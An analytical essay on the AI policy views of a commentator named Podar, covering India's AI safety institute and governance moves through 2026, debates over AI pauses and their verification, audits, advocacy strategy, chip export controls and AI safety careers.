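The first three are conditional, and they aren't equally strong. India's government counted over 38,000 AI chips in its subsidised computing scheme (Press Information Bureau, *India AI Governance Guidelines*, 2026), while the largest American sites each have several times as many. Rating work is easy to move, so a country that regulated it strictly might lose it. Modified open models are the most convincing case, because the local government may be the only one with authority over the person modifying the model. Podar doesn't make this argument in the post, despite their earlier work on open-source AI.

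The diplomatic route depends on what Southern governments want. Abungu and colleagues ask what would happen if they came to see highly capable AI as crucial to their development. Those governments might then resist limits on it, whereas African states supported limits on toxic waste.

### What India has done since

India announced a safety institute on 30 January 2025, according to NeGD's *Media Interaction on IndiaAI's safe & secure indigenous AI model* (2025). Podar had announced the report four days earlier, but the plan for the institute was older. In *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), India's IT ministry (MeitY) told parliament on 20 December 2024 that it had already consulted industry, academics, civil society and international bodies about the institute. It didn't answer the MP's question about whether the institute would advise or regulate.

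IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) described an institute that would act as a hub for universities and companies, with research that used Indian data and suited India's languages and society. This is close to what Podar and colleagues wanted. In October 2026 the institute had still not been formally constituted, although 13 projects were under way, according to Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026). In the same article, Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, complained that India had not produced a single AI safety benchmark. An opinion piece published that month, Hindustan Times' *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026), warned that without such an institute, others would define AI safety for the developing world.

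This delay doesn't fit the report's diagnosis very well. Podar and colleagues treat weak capacity as a gap that Northern partners should help fill, but India has many engineers and a funded national AI programme, and it still hasn't finished setting up the institute. Outside help might make more difference in smaller countries. *Exploring AISIs for the Global South*, from the Centre for Communication Governance, includes Brazil, Kenya and India in its survey of existing and upcoming institutes.

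India's AI governance guidelines came out in 2025, according to IndiaAI's *Government of India constitutes AI Governance and Economic Group*. One of their seven principles, "Innovation over Restraint", puts responsible innovation before caution, other things being equal. The drafting committee relied mainly on existing laws and voluntary measures, with targeted amendments where those fall short. It also recommended a national system for reporting AI incidents, a way of classifying risks based on harm in India, and mandatory human oversight in sensitive sectors. Podar's argument about local conditions would support the risk classification, but the preference for innovation is closer to the attitude that Abungu and colleagues worried about.

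Then, on 13 April 2026, the government set up a group of senior officials to coordinate AI policy, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology established AI Governance and Economic Group* (2026). An expert committee with members from industry associations and universities advises the group, according to IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*.

Between these steps, India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi on 16–20 February 2026. It was the first summit in the series held in the Global South, as South Centre notes in *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026). More than 100 countries took part and 88 signed the final declaration, according to Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* (2026). Podar and colleagues had asked for wider participation and an agenda that reflected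 Southern concerns, and the summit largely provided both. But the hosts also moved the emphasis from safety towards development, which makes the result mixed for somebody who wants the Global South included because it will make AI safer. Research ICT Africa welcomed this shift as a challenge to the narrow agendas of earlier summits.

The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026, and Sigdel (2026) argued in *Can the Majority World keep up in the AI race?* that global talks still lacked the voices of developing nations. India's minister told the meeting that the Global South must close its capacity gaps before it can take part meaningfully (IANS, *India remains committed to shape safe AI future*, 2026). Podar and colleagues had wanted Northern governments to work on capacity and participation at the same time.

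In late September, the American and Chinese presidents agreed to set up a channel to communicate about AI safety and incidents. Sudeep Shrivastava, chief operating officer of the IndiaAI Mission, responded that India and other countries must also help make the rules, Business Standard reported. Rediff's *Why India Needs A Unique AI Safety Framework* (2026) reported that industry experts were meanwhile asking for an Indian safety framework distinct from the American and European ones, with both voluntary and binding measures.

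On 8 October, India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month, with safety as its main concern, according to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). The paper was late by 6 December, and the ministry attributed the delay to recent progress in advanced models, as reported in Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). Foreign companies build most of these models.

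## What does Podar think of a pause, of audits and of how advocates work?

Podar would support a pause in developing more capable general AI systems if governments agreed on one, but thinks that anyone who proposes a pause should also say how it would end. They wrote this in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, where they have also posted short remarks on audits, chip exports and careers. All of these remarks are informal, and Podar wrote the pause comment after skimming the post they were answering. That post appeared on 9 October 2024, according to EA Forum's *AI moratorium*, a list of posts on the subject, and Podar probably replied later that month. Most of the other remarks are undated, though the forum lists them roughly from newest to oldest.

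### Stopping and starting again

The post argued that an international pause was feasible. In the standard version, governments would cap the computing power used to train any model until developers had shown that their models were safe. Podar replied that the means of verifying a pause were "rather weak" and that countries would have to build trust. A country that stops needs to know that its rivals have stopped too, but a data centre looks much the same from outside whether it is training a new model or running an old one.

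Later proposals treat this problem as central. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), trusted, visible and confidential ways to check claims about the most advanced AI could ease international tension. Confidentiality is probably the hard part, because inspectors have to see enough to rule out cheating without learning a company's secrets. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want the United States and China to lead a group of countries that would limit the size of training runs and curb dangerous kinds of research. They make verification a key part of the plan because the two countries don't trust each other.

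Podar's most useful point is that anyone arguing for a pause should state the "resume" conditions. Podar doubted that the alignment problem has a well-defined end point, since companies, governments and researchers share no definition of acceptable behaviour in an AI system. Without such conditions, the pause might collapse when one government lost patience, or go on indefinitely because nobody could prove that the work was finished.

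Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that would last until AI development can proceed without catastrophic risks, but this sets a goal without a test for whether it has been met. The moratorium on autonomous weapons in the CAIDP statement that Podar posted in November 2024 has the same weakness. It would last until comprehensive regulations existed, and states could argue for years about what counts as comprehensive.

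*Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, a rebuttal to a critic of pauses, argues that the point of a pause is to buy time to improve the situation. This is a decent reply to Podar. If it is right, a pause of fixed length could help even if nobody knew what solving alignment would look like. But governments would still need a rule for what happens when the pause ends.

### The politics of a pause

Podar also thought that a pause would be "a really bad look" for people in office. A politician would have to halt progress in a fashionable industry, with little precedent for doing so, anger the technology lobby and explain to voters why such an extreme step was necessary. Other industries would worry that they were next. In the United States, opponents would call the pause big government. Podar added that proposing a pause might make a country look weak and the technology seem even more important.

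Some American politicians have since taken the risk. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill in March 2026 for a moratorium on building data centres, and in September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced another to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. In *Press Play To Continue*, Leicht called pausing AI "bad policy and worse politics" and warned that the March proposal would crash the AI market. The bills are only weak evidence against Podar's prediction, because introducing a bill is much less risky for a politician than enforcing one would be.

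Charbel-Raphaël took nearly the opposite view on looking weak in *Charbel-Raphaël's Shortform*, during a 2026 dispute about AI companies. They argued that even a symbolic pause by one company would weaken the story that everyone must win the AI race, with acceptable downsides. They considered publishing a safety standard just talk, and thought the bottleneck was political will. Podar, however, was writing about governments, which may have more to lose by appearing to fall behind.

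The post had cited polls in which between 51% and 61% of Americans supported a pause. Podar gave these little weight because the wording of a question can shape the answer and respondents give up nothing by agreeing. Podar also doubted that the public understands the alignment problem well. The first two reasons are good, and the post also mentioned a poll in which only 4% picked AI as the likeliest cause of human extinction. The third matters less, since voters support many safety rules without understanding the engineering.

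Podar expected a pause to hurt the countries that hope to gain most from AI, many of them in the Global South, and wanted its supporters to weigh the harm of delaying more capable systems. How much these countries would lose depends on what is paused. The post proposed pausing only general-purpose systems that pursue goals on their own, and Scher and colleagues would preserve access to current, safe applications. Under either plan, a clinic could keep its diagnostic software but would wait longer for the next generation. Another commenter on the post thought that even a strictly enforced cap would slow AI only by a factor of about two to four, because developers would keep making their methods more efficient. The commenter considered it misleading to call this a pause. If the slowdown were that small, both the harm and the benefit would be smaller than Podar assumed.

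### Do policymakers still ignore existential risk?

In the same comment, Podar said that policy discussion rarely included existential risks. They based this on draft laws, frameworks and national strategies, and added that a recent report by the UN's advisory body on AI did not focus on such risks either.

This is no longer true of the US Congress, where the September bill is aimed at superintelligence. The EA Forum list also includes an account of how a cold email got the Finnish government to respond on regulating superintelligence. Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* covers a policy session where speakers called for pausing or slowing the race towards it. But nobody seems to have counted how often national strategies mention superintelligence, and those strategies were much of what Podar had been reading.

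The UN has made more progress on institutions. Its advisory body's September 2024 report recommended a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI, and member states launched both a year later, according to AEI's *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* (2025). Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) describes the new bodies as "mostly powerless" but says they could set agendas. Podar's remark was fair when he made it but is now out of date for at least one important legislature.

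### After a failed audit

An audit checks whether an AI model meets some standard of safety or fairness. Podar thinks nobody has a good answer to what should happen when a model fails an audit. On their forum profile, Podar listed "What do we do after auditing an AI model?" among the things they wanted help with.

Their reason is that researchers understand the inner workings of AI models too poorly to isolate and remove the mechanism behind a bad behaviour. They can retrain the model, but a better test score may not carry over to real use. When an aircraft part breaks, by contrast, investigators can usually find the fault and replace the part across the fleet.

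This makes repair difficult, but a regulator doesn't need to understand a fault to block a release. Drug regulators can turn down a medicine because of side effects that nobody can explain. The harder question may be who has the power to block a release. *Response to Coordinated Pausing* says that an auditor who asked a client to pause would face legal challenges, including claims for lost profit and disputes about the conditions for ending the pause. Auditors would also compete for clients, which might push them to be lenient.

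A public authority would avoid some of this. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty with strict oversight of models trained above a set amount of computing power. According to *New AI safety treaty paper out*, the forum post that announced the proposal, a network of AI safety institutes would oversee audits of the models, information security and governance practices, and would have authority to pause development. This would settle who can order a pause, but the developer would still have the same faulty model and face Podar's original question.

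### Words that anyone can define

Podar told civil society groups that they need to know what they mean by "explainable" and "algorithmic transparency". Podar warned that if advocates for AI safety don't specify the technical problems and try to answer them, someone else will "safety wash" the concerns away by making a system look safe without making it so. If a law required banks to explain automated loan refusals, for example, one bank might disclose the factors that changed the decision while another had a chatbot write a plausible paragraph afterwards, and both could say they had complied. Podar made a similar complaint about governments that agree to build "safe, trustworthy, and human-centric AI", comparing such agreements to inviting each regulator to write its own definition.

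In the talk *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, Miranda Bogen said that disagreement over key terms can derail a whole process, and that earlier speakers had already given two or three definitions of an audit.

Podar has changed their mind about when technical specifications should be written. They had found it "quite concerning" that working groups usually write them only after policymakers have set broad goals, because this leaves room for conflicting interpretations and safety washing. They later replied to their own post, "Updated away from this generally- there is a balance." The complaints about vague words appear to be more recent, so Podar probably no longer objects to the order of work but still wants clear definitions. The change makes sense, since a parliament that wrote detailed tests into law would have to amend them for each generation of models. *The Necessity of AI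 Audit Standards Boards* (2024) argues that static standards can't address the risks and that a permanent body should keep developing them.

Podar also worried that people in AI policy focus too much on generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. The boom has also brought money to robotics companies, and robots create different risks. If advocates win good tests for chatbots, they may have to repeat the campaign for robots while companies keep developing them. Podar said that this narrow focus "might almost certainly be net-negative". The wording makes his confidence unclear, and the claim is probably too strong, because rules on incident reporting or liability could cover both kinds of system. Technical tests transfer less well because different types of model need different audit methods, as *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* also points out.

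In another post, Podar said that the real danger comes partly from AI "getting good enough" that people over-rely on it and hand tasks over. Their example was Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a computer's warning of an American missile attack to be a false alarm. Podar describes Petrov as deciding not to fire back, although Petrov's job was to report attacks, not launch missiles. The example still supports the point, since Petrov distrusted the warning partly because the system was new, and a system with twenty years of correct warnings would have been much harder to doubt.

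### Getting a hearing

After working with organisations outside effective altruism, Podar concluded that people worried about existential risk should pay more attention to present harms, because this would get policymakers' attention and make it easier to work with groups that regard talk of extinction as fringe. Podar wrote that governments move in small steps, perhaps monitoring a risk before they require audits, and that everyone who meets with an official believes their own issue is the most pressing. A commenter agreed, comparing a modest policy to repapering one wall and an ambitious one to tearing down the house.

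Others treat present and future harms as competing priorities. Price and Connelly describe how concern about existential risk reached the White House and 10 Downing Street, and how critics, including the journal *Nature*, wanted people to discuss immediate risks instead. Podar's approach could bring the two groups together, but officials who hear mainly about biased software may write rules that address only that. Allies may also feel misled if they later learn that advocates raised bias to draw attention to future harms.

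Podar recommended human rights language for similar reasons, since governments already accept respect for human rights as a norm. Podar also noted that the UN human rights chief had called in 2021 for a moratorium on the sale and use of AI systems until adequate safeguards were in place, though the call covered only systems that pose a serious risk to human rights. The example also shows that a demand to stop something can seem respectable when a senior official makes it.

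Podar wanted more effective altruists to answer public consultations, and rarely heard anyone on the forum discuss them. One commenter suspected that years of such submissions, starting with evidence to a parliamentary inquiry on robotics and AI in 2016, had played a big role in making existential risk research respectable in Britain before the government's "big moves" on AI. *Reconfiguring Resilience for Existential Risk* (Maas, Cooke and colleagues, 2021) was a similar submission, made on behalf of a Cambridge research centre in response to the Cabinet Office's call for evidence on national resilience. The commenter's account is plausible, but the submissions would have taken about seven years to have this effect, and ChatGPT and a series of public warnings from scientists also came just before the government acted.

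Podar is more critical of policy research. They complained that much of it seems to have an agenda, when its purpose is to inform people, and feared that this damages trust in the whole field. This complaint is in some tension with the advice to choose whichever framing gets an initial hearing. A submission to a ministry can reasonably argue for a position, while a study should be able to reach either conclusion, but Podar doesn't make this distinction. Their own report on the Global South uses historical examples chosen to support inclusion, so by a strict standard it has an agenda too.

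Podar also thought that people confuse "movement with progress". A draft can become a bill and still leave important details, such as what counts as high risk, for companies to influence later. Podar's example of a "uniquely bad idea" was a national youth council without a mandate. Policymakers who used to ignore one youth organisation would now ignore a council of them, while the person who proposed it would be satisfied. This argument is fairly persuasive because Podar had represented a youth organisation. Podar suggested instead recommending things that build on or change the status quo.

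### Chips and rivalry with China

Podar called the Biden administration's controls on chip exports "a step in the right direction". The controls convinced Podar that governments could influence AI through the supply of computing power. But Podar thought American officials mainly wanted to hold back China's technology, while people in AI safety wanted to slow dangerous development everywhere. Podar expected this difference to divide the two groups eventually, and thought the controls made China more likely to treat AI as a race.

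The post isn't dated, but the wording suggests that Biden was still in office. If Podar was right, the controls make a pause easier in one way, because a cap on training is easier to enforce when few countries can get the chips. But they also make it harder, because Scher and colleagues' plan needs China as a joint leader, and China has little reason to help enforce limits that look like a way to keep it behind. The channel on AI safety that the American and Chinese presidents agreed to set up in September 2026 suggests that the rivalry hasn't ruled out all cooperation.

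### Careers in AI safety

Podar thought that effective altruists did "a terrible job" of telling people how hard it is to find work in AI safety, and that newcomers relied too much on the movement's own resources. Podar suggested that 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, be more open about the odds in its calls, and that organisations publish figures such as "Only 10 out of 300 last year got selected".

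A notice that 290 people failed last year might put off talented people who doubt their qualifications, unless it also explained what the ten had in common. In another comment, Podar said that such doubts often keep talented people from applying, and that cultures "particularly in the global south" punish people for being uncertain. Podar wished that someone had told them earlier to apply.

One commenter expected hiring to improve quickly because more money would come in and funders would back many new organisations. They said technical training would be useful elsewhere in the industry even to people who found no safety job, though policy training would be less so. They also said career guides tend to suit people who can afford months without work. Another commenter expected organisations to grow slowly and painfully however much money they had. The first replied that growth would come from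 new organisations, especially training programmes, but someone else doubted that founding good ones would be any easier.

Later accounts slightly favour the pessimists. In *New talent is coming to AI safety. What happens next?*, 13 people with an average of 15 years' professional experience described entering the field as their most complicated career change. A sample of 13 can't show whether jobs have become scarcer, and applicants and posts may both have increased. An employer who wanted to hire generalists, writing under *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (2026), doubted the common advice to write publicly. The employer said applicants should show that they can do the job, but admitted that this is hard for generalist roles.

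Podar's own remedy was to look outside the movement. They thought effective altruists collect credentials from one another to impress grantmakers, who would probably rather they worked elsewhere and introduced new people to the movement's concerns. Much AI safety research now happens in companies and non-profits rather than universities, as Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes, so outsiders have fewer familiar ways in. In a gentler early comment, Podar advised newcomers to focus on doing some good before trying to optimise it, and said effective altruism was a set of values people could bring to almost any career.
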